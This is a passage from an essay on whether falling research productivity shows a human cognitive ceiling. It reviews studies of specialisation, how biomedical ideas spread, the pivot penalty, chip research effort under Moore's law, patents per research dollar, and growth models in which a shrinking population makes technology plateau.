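The biggest spatial item is the arrival of more inventors, which would happen on a growing circle even if the gaps between them never widened. The economists count it as spatial because the circle's growth in their model depends partly on spacing. As a result, the spatial share is, oddly, highest when inventors spread out most slowly. When the economists tried other assumptions about how fast the entry cost rises, the share ranged from 33%, with the gap growing by 1.7% a year, to 55%, with the gap growing by 0.8% a year.

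Excluding the extra inventors, widening gaps account for about 18% of the fall in research productivity, nearly all because each inventor spends more. The drag on productivity accounts for 0.11 points, only 2% of the total. This drag is the item most relevant to a cognitive ceiling, because it includes the loss from inventors learning less from one another. It is also the only spatial item based on a statistical link between patent similarity and productivity growth. The other two follow from the model's formulas, with the circle growing at 2.67% a year. A rough direct measure of the range of patented ideas grew by only about 0.5% a year, although the economists argue that it misses most of the expansion.

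So the finding that spreading out explains 40% of the decline supports the ceiling argument much less than it seems to. Most of that 40% comes from researchers working on more problems, which a society can keep supporting as long as it has the people and the money.

### Counting specialities and their experts

A long-run count of specialities and their experts would directly test the claim that specialities multiply while the experts in each grow scarce, but no such count exists. Researchers have published snapshots and indirect measures, and their results don't all agree.

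The closest thing to a census is Klavans and Boyack's *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017), which used citations to sort 58 million documents into 91,726 topics. In 2010, about 33,800 of these topics, over a third, had fewer than 10 authors, while 9,400 had 100 or more and the largest had about 3,500. (Someone who published on several topics counted as a fraction of an author in each.) These counts depend on how finely research is divided. Klavans and Boyack aimed for about 100,000 topics, partly because historians of science put a mature research community at around 100 people and about 10 million people were publishing. They mention a similar system at Leiden University with only about 4,000 categories, which would average some 2,500 researchers each instead of about 100.

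Even the usual size of a speciality is uncertain. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2019) cites one estimate of about 100 core researchers and another of about 1,000 researchers in total.

*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) covers a longer period and measures how varied the titles of scientific articles are. Milojević counted the different phrases in samples of 10,000 title phrases, each drawn from roughly 3,000 articles. Over 60 to 130 years of physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the number of different phrases per sample grew only a few-fold, while the number of articles grew 100- to 1,000-fold. In physics, the growth in variety has slowed since the mid-1980s.

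This measure comes from samples of equal size, so it shows how varied a field is, not how many specialities it contains. A field ten times larger could have many small specialities that a sample of 3,000 articles would miss. If the number of topics grew in line with the measure, each topic would now have far more articles than it used to, which is the opposite of what the ceiling argument requires.

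Patent categories also suggest that the number of people per speciality has grown. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied the roughly 161,000 codes that the US Patent Office used to describe technologies. Some 150,000 already applied to at least one patent by the late nineteenth century, and few have appeared since, while the number of patents has kept growing. The data exaggerate the slowdown in new codes, because when examiners create a code, they also apply it to every earlier patent that fits. A technology that became a speciality in 1990 could therefore appear in the data as early as 1850.

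The share of patents that introduce a new combination of codes has stayed at about 60% for nearly two hundred years. Specialities may be multiplying where older technologies are combined. If so, the scarce people would be those who understand both technologies, and nobody has counted them either.

### A toy calculation

With no real count to go on, an invented example can at least show what the claim requires. Suppose there are 10 million researchers and 50,000 specialities, with each researcher in one speciality. The average speciality has 200 people. Suppose also that it needs at least 20 to stay alive, because people have to check one another's work and train their successors. If specialities grow by 3% a year and researchers by 1%, the average speciality shrinks by about 2% a year. It has to shrink tenfold to reach the minimum, which takes

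ln(10) / 0.02 ≈ 115 years

By then there would be about 32 million researchers in 1.6 million specialities. Progress could continue after that, but more slowly, because the number of specialities could grow only as fast as the number of researchers, at 1% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, people could open a new speciality only by closing an old one.

These numbers are made up, and the 115 years depend mostly on the difference between the two growth rates. If the number of researchers also grew by 3% a year, the average speciality would never shrink. In the past it may have grown even faster. Publications have grown by about 4% a year, and Bornmann and colleagues cite evidence that scientists each publish no more than they used to, after adjusting for shared authorship. So the growth in papers probably came mostly from more researchers. Price pointed out that the number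 of researchers can't keep growing that fast forever.

Fields can also merge, and people can abandon knowledge they no longer need. *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty by Combining Key Sources, Title Words* (2017) describes science as repeatedly reorganising itself, with specialities appearing and disappearing. If enough specialities merged or closed to cut their net growth from 3% to 1%, the average would stay at 200 people forever. Nobody knows the real rate. Klavans and Boyack report that about 44% of research fronts disappear by the next period when researchers group papers year by year, but that most topics last for many years when researchers group citations over ten years or more.

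The minimum of 20 might also be too high. If five people were enough, it would take about 184 years to reach that minimum. During the Second World War, the number of physics papers in Milojević's data fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but the range of topics did not shrink. A field can apparently keep its breadth for a few years with far fewer active people, though this doesn't show that it could do so for a generation.

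Better summaries and textbooks would also help by letting one person keep up with several specialities. If everyone could belong to two instead of one, the average speciality would have twice as many people, which would delay the minimum by 35 years. To delay it indefinitely, people would have to keep widening their expertise, but so far they have narrowed it. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that the share of new scientists who range widely across fields fell between 1900 and 2020 in all ten disciplines it covered.

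## Biomedical research: new ideas reach fewer fields

A society of narrow experts can keep advancing as long as good ideas move between specialities. Physicists developed X-ray crystallography to study crystals, and biologists later used it to work out the double helix of DNA. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, found that concepts that first appeared in 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely within biomedicine than those from 1980.

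### Following new terms through PubMed

Berkes and Gaetani searched PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, for terms that first appeared in an abstract between 1980 and 2009. They used papers from the 1970s to identify terms already in use. They kept only terms listed in a standard medical thesaurus, which also let them treat "HIV" and "human immunodeficiency virus" as one concept. They then dropped concepts that were not adopted in at least three papers within ten years, which left about 42,000. The most popular, "immunodeficiency virus", appeared in 1986 and was used in 15,189 papers over the next ten years.

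The economists used a language model to measure the distance between papers' abstracts, much as Ganguli and colleagues compared patents. For example, a 1996 paper on how fruit flies fight fungi is 0.33 away from another paper on fly immunity, 0.58 from one on immunity in mammals and 0.74 from one on an unrelated subject. The breadth of a concept is the median distance between the papers that used it in its first year and the papers that used it within ten years.

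Breadth fell by about 0.06 between 1980 and 2009, after adjusting for subject and for the number of papers that introduced and adopted each concept. That is about a quarter of the gap between fly immunity and mammalian immunity. So by 2009 the typical adopter worked somewhat closer to where the idea started, though often still in a different specialty.

Growing similarity among biomedical papers can't explain the decline in breadth, though it could have lowered breadth even if ideas spread as widely as before. As a placebo test, Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subject categories, and repeated this 12 times. The distances to the random papers rose slightly, whereas they would have fallen if papers had become more alike. The test also offers some evidence against changes in writing style as the cause. Rewriting the fruit-fly abstract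 in plain language moved it by 0.196, more than three times the whole decline, but a general change in style should have affected the random papers too.

The median describes the typical adopter, but technology may depend more on a few unusual ones. Only a handful of biologists were needed to bring crystallography into their field. The data here would not capture that case, because they cover only the health and life sciences. Across science more broadly, *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that an index of generalisation, meaning work that brings distant fields together, rose over time. Both findings could be right if more papers combine distant fields while the typical new concept stays closer to the field it came from.

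### Why deeper ideas come in more technical language

Berkes and Gaetani explain the decline with a choice that every scientist makes when writing. Technical language is precise, which helps nearby experts use an idea, but distant readers can't follow it. In their model, the share of potential users in a field who understand an idea well enough to adopt it is

ζ − λkᵠi/aᵖ − ηka

Here i is the field's distance from the idea's origin, on a scale from 0 to 1, k is the idea's depth, meaning its distance from self-evident principles, and a is how accessible the language is. The other letters are positive constants. The middle term is the loss from distance, which plainer language reduces, and the last term is the loss from imprecision, which plainer language increases for everyone. If the exponent φ on depth is below 1, the loss from imprecision grows faster with depth than the benefit of plain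 language does, so scientists write more technically as their ideas get deeper.

Scientists in the model also care more about readers in nearby fields. The table compares an unbiased scientist with a strongly biased one, who gives a field a tenth of the way across less than half the weight of the home field. The numbers are invented (ζ = 1, λ = 0.1, η = 0.0125, φ = 0.5, p = 1, with depths of 1 and 16):

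| Idea and scientist | Adoption in home field | Adoption in most distant field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow idea, unbiased | 97.5% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Shallow idea, biased | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| Deep idea, unbiased | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Deep idea, biased | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The bias lowers adoption by one percentage point for the shallow idea and by ten for the deep one. But even when the scientist values all fields equally, adoption falls from 95% for the shallow idea to 60% for the deep one. Better incentives would therefore help more as knowledge deepened, but most of the loss in this example would remain.

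### How much depth and language explain

Berkes and Gaetani estimate depth by how specialised the authors who introduce a concept are, meaning how much their papers from the previous five years cluster in a few fields. They measure how common an abstract's wording is by the share of its words that appear in at least 0.1% of other abstracts from that year. Between 1980 and 2009, their depth measure rose by about a third of a standard deviation and the share of common words fell by about four percentage points. Concepts from more specialised authors were also described in more technical language and spread less widely, as the theory predicts.

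But these links are too weak to explain much of the trend. Multiplying the rise in the depth measure (0.04) by its estimated effect on breadth (−0.044) gives a fall in breadth of 0.002, or 3% of the actual decline. The same calculation for language gives a fall of 0.011, or 18%. Together they account for about a fifth of the decline, and for only 13% under the strictest controls. The depth measure also explains only about 6% of the shift towards technical language. True depth could matter much more, because measuring it imprecisely makes a real effect look smaller, but these data can't show that it does.

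Author specialisation is a doubtful measure of how much there is to learn in a field, because people specialise for other reasons. Jones also had evidence of longer training, whereas Berkes and Gaetani have evidence only of narrower specialisation, which career incentives alone could produce. Among nearly 30,000 successful biomedical researchers, de Rassenfosse and colleagues found that papers got about 25% more citations for each standard deviation increase in their author's specialisation, and as much as 75% more early in a career. A young scientist who wants a job therefore has a good reason to specialise even if there is no more to learn in the field than before.

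The evidence that language matters is better. Berkes and Gaetani compared how the same concept fared in different fields, so the quality and generality of the idea could not affect the result. When the share of words familiar to a field was one standard deviation higher, the field was more than five percentage points more likely to adopt the concept. Some of this difference may reflect relevance, since fields that share a vocabulary often share problems. Berkes and Gaetani adjusted for how relevant each broad subject was to each field, but not for the relevance of each concept.

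Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, found that scientific abstracts became steadily harder to read between 1881 and 2015. They studied 709,577 abstracts and linked the decline to general scientific jargon. Jargon that all scientists share probably excludes the public more than it excludes a scientist from the next field. The trend isn't universal. According to *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, abstracts about eye medicine became slightly easier to read from 2000 until October 2023, then suddenly much harder. Knowledge of the eye can't have deepened that quickly, so readability can change a lot for other reasons.

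Differences in terminology can also separate researchers who would understand each other's work. Several branches of biology use agent-based models, which simulate many individual cells or animals following simple rules. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) found a marked separation between these branches, even though they share the same mathematical and computational foundations. It suggests that differing terms make relevant papers harder to find. Better search tools could solve this problem without researchers having to learn more.

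### A human maximum without a plateau

Berkes and Gaetani also put their mechanism into a model of economic growth, and this model contains an explicit cognitive limit. New ideas get deeper as knowledge accumulates, but their depth can never exceed k_max, the greatest depth within reach of human minds. The stock of knowledge K grows according to

K(next year) = K + hMK

where h sets how fast new ideas arrive and M is the average share of potential users who adopt them. The growth rate is therefore hM. As ideas approach the maximum depth, M falls towards a constant that is still above zero, so growth slows down and then continues at a lower steady rate.

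With h at 2% a year, a maximum depth of 16 and the numbers in the table, knowledge grows at first by about 1.9% a year. Growth then falls towards 1.2% a year if scientists are unbiased and 1% if they are biased. At those rates, knowledge keeps doubling indefinitely, every 58 and 70 years respectively.

The economists partly assumed this outcome by choosing constants that keep adoption above zero in every field. But dropping the maximum would not necessarily produce a plateau. If depth rose in proportion to knowledge, scientists could write ever more technically for ever fewer neighbours. Adoption would shrink towards zero without reaching it, and knowledge would keep growing, but more and more slowly.

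The assumption that new ideas keep arriving in proportion to existing knowledge is the main thing preventing a plateau in the model. Even when ideas are as deep as humans can manage, people in the model keep finding more at that depth. Someone who believes in a ceiling would say that ideas at that depth run out and that the next ones are too deep for anyone to find. The PubMed data can't settle this, because they cover only ideas that somebody found.

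### The pivot penalty

People can also carry ideas between fields by changing fields. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, used millions of papers and patents to measure what happens when people do this. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. They scored the difference from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no overlap. If an author used to cite two journals equally and now cites only one of them, the score is about 0.29. For patents, they compared technology classes instead of journals.

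The further researchers pivot from their earlier work, the less impact their papers tend to have. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the top 5% of their field and year by citations, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. This penalty appears almost everywhere in science and patenting, and it has grown over the past five decades. This is what we would expect if each field took longer and longer to learn.

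Researchers may pivot because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at pivots prompted by outside shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) likewise links pivoting to lower citation impact among scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues, although those who stuck closest to their old topics lost more funding. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator of an earlier version of the pivot-penalty study raised the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences as alternative explanations, and questioned the use of journals rather than fields.

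Citations also depend on whether readers know and trust the author, so the penalty reflects both the difficulty of learning a new field and being unknown in it. New doctoral students are a useful comparison because they have little reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to one American university in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*. An average change of field was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, about the same as a drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grades on a 4-point scale. Enrolled students who had changed fields graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time, but they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

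This suggests that crossing between fields slows beginners somewhat, probably because they have more to learn, but does little lasting damage to their work. The admissions result may have partly social causes, though. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, although this estimate was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance.

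The penalty can also reverse. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who stayed close to their earlier work published more but had less impact per paper. Deep learning, like quantum mechanics in the 1920s, made some old expertise less valuable. Among the successful biomedical researchers that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied, larger changes of direction from one three-year period to the next were associated with more citations. This suggests that a good researcher can benefit from a move, given enough time.

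### Whether better incentives would help

Berkes and Gaetani think institutions are partly to blame, because hiring committees and funders mostly reward recognition within a field. They want funders and universities to give more credit for influence in other fields, and journals to reward clear writing. *Prestigious but less interdisciplinary* (2025) found that research in prestigious medical journals tends to be less interdisciplinary than research in other journals, so ambitious scientists may have a reason to stay within their field. But Berkes and Gaetani never measure the bias towards nearby readers. In their model, it stays constant and worsens a decline that is driven by depth.

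Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, go further and deny that good ideas have become scarce. They blame stagnation on the rise of citation counts as the main way to judge scientists, which discourages early work on unproven ideas. Few people cited the biologists who isolated a heat-loving bacterium near a hot spring in Yellowstone in 1967, but in the 1980s the bacterium's heat-resistant enzyme made it practical to automate the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA and is now a standard laboratory tool.

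Citation counts and accumulated knowledge both grew over the same decades, so the trend alone can't separate the two explanations, but seeing what happens when incentives change can. Bhattacharya and Packalen cite a study in which funding that tolerated early failure led to 97% more breakthrough papers. The effect on the scientists involved was large, but it doesn't show that their ideas reached more distant fields.

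Berkes and Gaetani cite more direct evidence on language from Mumtaz (2025), who showed that companies use more academic research when someone translates the findings into accessible language. At least some of the readers at those companies were already able to use the research but needed a better explanation. A cognitive limit would apply to ideas that capable outsiders still couldn't use after a good explanation, and nobody has measured how common such ideas are.

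## Computer chips: more researchers for the same rate of progress

Longer training, narrower expertise and slower-spreading ideas are all reasons to expect technological progress to get harder, but none of them measures progress itself. Computer chips allow a more direct test, because engineers can count the transistors (tiny switches) on each chip. Since the early 1970s, the number has doubled about every two years, a regularity called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who studied inventors.)

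### Counting researchers by what they cost

In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) started from a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is research spending divided by the average income of college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This way, a general rise in salaries doesn't look like more research. A researcher who earns half as much as another also counts half as much.

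The economists added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also research other things, so the economists counted their spending in proportion to the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while growth stayed at about 35% a year. If effort in 1971 was 1 unit, each unit produced 35% growth then and only 1.9% in 2014. Research productivity therefore halved about every ten years.

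Other ways of dividing up the companies' spending give a fall in research productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Researchers duplicating each other's work could explain part of the fall. If doubling the number of researchers increases their combined output by only 68%, the 18-fold rise in effort was equivalent to about a 9-fold rise, and research productivity fell about 9-fold.

A post on the blog Nintil raises the possibility that some companies, Intel in particular, got worse at research. Counting Intel alone, research productivity fell 347-fold. But Intel was three years old in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth from a start-up into a large company. Even in 2014, on these numbers, Intel did less than a fifth of the industry's research, which is too little to explain the overall trend.

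The choice to measure progress as percentage growth matters more. Density rose about three-million-fold over the period, so each unit of effort in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. By that measure, chip researchers became much more productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

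### Chips got harder more slowly than most things

Research productivity can fall quickly because each advance makes the next one much harder, or because a field is advancing very fast. To separate these, Bloom and colleagues write

growth rate of technology = a × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and a is a constant. When A rises by 1%, research productivity falls by about β%. When A doubles, effort has to be 2^β times as large to keep the growth rate the same:

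| What improves | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times as much |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times as much |

Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but they have by far the lowest β in the table. Each doubling of density made the next one only slightly harder. Research productivity fell so far because the industry went through more than twenty doublings.

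These estimates depend on how the economists count research. A narrower count for corn gives a β of 7.2, and one of the two counts for cotton shows research productivity rising. For the whole economy, different assumptions about wages lower β to 2.5 or 2.6, according to the online appendix by Bloom and colleagues (2019). The appendix also reports that the number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

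Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Growth slowed by less than a factor of two, and the rest of the fall in productivity comes from growth not speeding up as research expanded. The national figure might mislead if researchers spread out over more products, and Ganguli and colleagues attribute about 40% of the decline to this. This explanation is weaker for chips, because the chip data cover a single product.

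### Why falling productivity doesn't imply a ceiling

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and causes of progress, argues in *Draft for comment* that people often misread this research as a prediction of stagnation. Growth depends on both research productivity and research effort. If productivity halves every ten years while effort doubles, the growth rate stays the same, which is roughly what happened with chips.

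Even with constant research effort, the equation sets no upper limit on chip density. Physical limits aside, if the chip industry had kept its effort at the 2014 level, the next doubling would have taken just over two years, and each later one about 15% longer than the one before. Density would still have risen a thousandfold in about 43 years, compared with 20 years at the old pace.

The same calculation gives much slower progress for the whole economy. If β is 3.4 and growth starts at 1% a year, the first doubling takes about 280 years and the second nearly 3,000. With a β of 2.5, the two doublings take about 190 and 1,050 years. Crawford is right that this isn't a plateau, but people living through the second doubling could hardly tell it from one.

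Future progress therefore depends heavily on whether research effort can keep growing. Crawford points out that a growing economy can pay for more research without spending a larger share of its income. But economic growth alone doesn't increase effort as Bloom and colleagues measure it, because researchers' salaries rise too. Effort grows only if the population grows or a larger share of resources goes to research, and that share can't exceed 100%. Crawford accepts that total population will eventually limit the number of researchers.

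Crawford also expects better tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes, to help people find ideas. They surely do, but the measured decline already reflects their help, as do the trends among inventors.

### Three companies at the leading edge

In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips. By 2026, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States were mass-producing the newest generation. All three buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, from the only company that sells them, ASML in the Netherlands.

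The price of factories explains this more simply than the shortage of experts that the ceiling argument predicts. A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more, so the market has room for only a few, however many teams could learn to run one. Expertise was also scarce earlier in the industry's history. The first microprocessor depended on Federico Faggin, and four decades of steady doubling followed.

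Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly. Nvidia's A100 processor of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its Blackwell processor of 2024 had 104 billion on each of two pieces, both about the same size as the A100's. At that rate, density doubles in a little over four years instead of two. Joining the two pieces gave Blackwell 208 billion transistors in total, so the number per product still doubled about every two years. These are one company's chips, but TSMC also advertises a density gain of only about 15% for the process it brought into mass production in late 2025.

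Part of this slowdown is physical. At room temperature, the random motion of electrons limits how sharply a conventional transistor can switch off, so engineers can't keep lowering the voltage without letting current leak. From the mid-2000s, voltages stopped falling in step with size, chips became harder to cool, and clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz. Even a cleverer engineer could get past this limit only by finding a different kind of switch.

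Other physical limits are further away than the name "2-nanometre" implies. It is a marketing term, and neighbouring transistor gates on such a chip are still more than 40 nanometres apart. Engineers can also stack transistors. They understand the main obstacles and have working prototypes that overcome some of them, but making billions of copies cheaply is much harder. So the present slowdown seems to have mostly physical and economic causes. This doesn't rule out some cognitive limit, because a more capable mind might find a cheaper method sooner.

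Chip progress might also be slower without advanced AI because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of leading-edge chips. With fewer customers, manufacturers would have less money for research.

### More patents from each research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything that stops good ideas from raising productivity also looks like a shortage of ideas. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy. Crop yields would stagnate even though the plant breeders had succeeded.

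In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by studying how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth. They used confidential Census Bureau records to build a panel of American companies from 1977 to 2021, and matched the companies to their patents.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half. Among publicly listed companies they fell, which may be why earlier economists, who often studied only those companies, saw a decline. Extra spending also seemed to bring more patents than before. A company that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s.

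The economists also checked whether companies were patenting less over time for a given amount of research. They found a clear decline in only 2 of 18 versions of this test. But one of those two uses ordinary patents and ordinary research spending, the most obvious way to do the test, so the evidence against a decline is weaker than it looks from the count alone.

Patents also remained as closely linked to growth as before. In the late 1970s, companies whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker over five years. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. Fort and colleagues used a similar analysis to divide up the total sales growth of patenting companies, shown here in percentage points per decade:

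| Period | Total growth | Linked to patents | Linked to employment | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1987 | 7 | 5 | 10 | −7 |
| 1987–1997 | 38 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| 1997–2007 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 2007–2017 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

(Some rows don't add up because of rounding, and the second row is partly inflated because the economic census began to cover finance in 1992.) Patents contributed a few points in every decade, while the other factors went from strongly positive to negative. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping rivals out. Some of the gains may also have moved abroad with manufacturing, where American sales figures miss them.

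But research spending roughly tripled over the period, and the contribution of patents to growth did not. Bloom and colleagues define this as falling research productivity. Suppose 100 researchers each produce one patent per year, adding 10% to an existing stock of 1,000. Once the stock reaches 10,000, 10% growth takes 1,000 researchers, even though each still produces one patent per year. So exponential growth can get harder to achieve even if ideas are no harder to find. Fort and colleagues reply that growth in the national stock of patents has not slowed over the period, which leaves open why faster growth in patents did not bring faster growth in output.

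One answer is that patents are a poor measure of ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and they patent others mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with citations from other companies and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures were also higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged and then fell back. The steady link between patents and sales also suggests that patents haven't become worthless. But a patent can raise a company's sales by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the economy as a whole. The link may also arise partly because companies that are already growing file more patents.

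Markets are a more plausible explanation for the recent slowdown than for the whole decline. Asterisk cites evidence that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones. That could have held back growth in recent decades, but it can't easily explain why growth failed to speed up in the mid-twentieth century, when research was already expanding rapidly. It explains even less about chips, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on whether the best company wins the most customers, yet keeping that number doubling still took far more research.

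### Whether newer researchers are less able

Average productivity per researcher might also fall because the people doing research have changed. If the most talented people go into research first, a growing workforce has to draw on people less suited to it. Fort and colleagues credit this explanation to Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns to Research* that such a decline is temporary.

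Suppose the research workforce doubles and the newcomers are half as productive as existing researchers. Total output rises by 50%, so output per researcher falls by 25%. Once the share of workers in research stops growing, output per researcher stops falling, even if the problems are no easier.

Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure already accounts for a fall in average talent, because less able researchers earn less and therefore count for less. That works only if pay closely tracks research ability. A mediocre chip engineer may earn nearly as much as a brilliant one, in which case a fall in average talent would show up in the measure as a fall in research productivity.

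Selection can't explain the whole decline in chip research productivity, though. Effort rose 18-fold without any increase in the growth rate, so if selection were the only cause, the added seventeen-eighteenths of the research would have to have contributed nothing. Companies are unlikely to have paid for decades of useless work, so the problems probably got harder too.

### What each account predicts without AI

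If Bloom and colleagues are right, a world without AI would keep advancing but would need more and more researchers to do so. Research effort across the economy would have to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady. If 3% of workers did research at the start, nearly all workers would have to do it after five doublings, or about 65 years, so growth would have to slow well before then. Chips could keep improving for much longer with a modest increase in effort, at least until they reached physical limits.

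If markets are the main problem, the same researchers could produce faster growth once good ideas spread more easily between companies. A government could test this by increasing competition, without training more scientists. If selection is the main problem, research productivity should stop falling once researchers stop growing as a share of all workers, so a stable number of researchers could sustain steady growth.

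If people were approaching a cognitive ceiling, research productivity should fall faster and faster until additional researchers achieved almost nothing. In the US economy, it fell about 4.7-fold between the 1960s and the 1980s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. A burst of growth in the 1990s, when computers and the internet spread, helped to slow the decline, so these figures can't rule out a ceiling further ahead, but they give no sign that Americans were already close to one.

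## A shrinking population: a plateau without any cognitive limit

If steady growth takes more and more researchers, it depends on how many people there are to recruit. The world's population will probably peak this century and then fall. In the standard economic model of research, a population that keeps falling makes technology level off at a finite limit, even if no problem is too hard for human minds.

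### The idea-production equation

The equation Bloom and colleagues used for chips needs only one change, which is to count researchers and allow for duplicated work:

growth rate of A = a × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. When the number of researchers rises by 1%, their combined output rises by λ%, so λ (lambda) is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. As before, β measures how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. The equation does not make any advance impossible.

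Set A to 1 today and call today's growth rate g. What happens next depends on N.

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Then N^λ grows by λn a year, which speeds technology up, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology, which slows it down. Growth settles at the rate where the two cancel out:

long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

If the number of researchers stays constant, only A changes, and the growth rate is gA^(−β). Multiplying this by βA^β gives the yearly increase in A^β, which is always βg. So A^β rises in a straight line from 1, and after t years

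A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

This keeps rising forever, but more and more slowly.

Now suppose the number of researchers falls at a rate η (eta). The yearly increase in A^β starts at βg as before, but it shrinks by a factor of e^(−ληt). All the increases from now to the end of time add up to βg/(λη), so technology approaches a limit:

A = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

Here are the three futures with g = 1%, β = 3 (close to the estimate for the whole US economy) and λ = 1:

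| Years from now | Researchers grow by 1% a year | Constant number | Researchers fall by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 7.62 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 40.4 | 3.14 | 1.59 |

A research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year will do only as much research in all the future as today's workforce would do in 100 years. Technology therefore levels off at 1.59 times today's level, which a constant workforce would reach after 100 years.

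### An S-curve from headcount alone

Technology could grow roughly exponentially while the number of researchers was growing. Under the same equation, it gradually levels off once that number starts to fall for good. This S-shaped curve would appear even if human minds had no limit, so flattening alone can't prove that people have reached a cognitive ceiling.

An observer could tell a plateau caused by a shrinking population from a cognitive ceiling by looking at what each researcher achieves. At a cognitive ceiling, even a full workforce would achieve almost nothing. At the limit in the table, A^β is 4, so each remaining researcher still adds a quarter of the percentage growth that a researcher adds today, but too few remain to make a visible difference.

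### The Empty Planet

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) calls this outcome the Empty Planet, where living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Jones calculates that if technology starts out growing by 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, income per person ends up only 60–90% above today's level. The 90% figure is for a case with more duplication of research (λ = 0.75) but a slower fall in research productivity (β = 2).

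Income would plateau under a shrinking population even if ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0). In that case, a constant population produces exponential growth forever, but if the population falls by 1% a year, income levels off at about 2.7 times today's level. A higher β lowers the plateau.

Most of the remaining progress would come early. With these numbers, technology would get halfway to its limit in about 50 to 75 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures match a population decline of 0.5% a year.)

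The survivors would get richer by inheriting everyone else's machines only if the population fell faster than the machines wore out. Jones puts the wear at 3–5% a year or more, compared with a population decline of perhaps 1% or less.

Better education could in principle make up for a shrinking population, but only if each generation were more capable than the last by a constant percentage, forever. Jones finds this implausible, because every generation starts from scratch and 16 years of schooling can't produce endless growth in ability. So the model does assume that people won't keep getting better at research indefinitely, though it doesn't assume that any problem is beyond human minds.

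### How soon and how fast the population might fall

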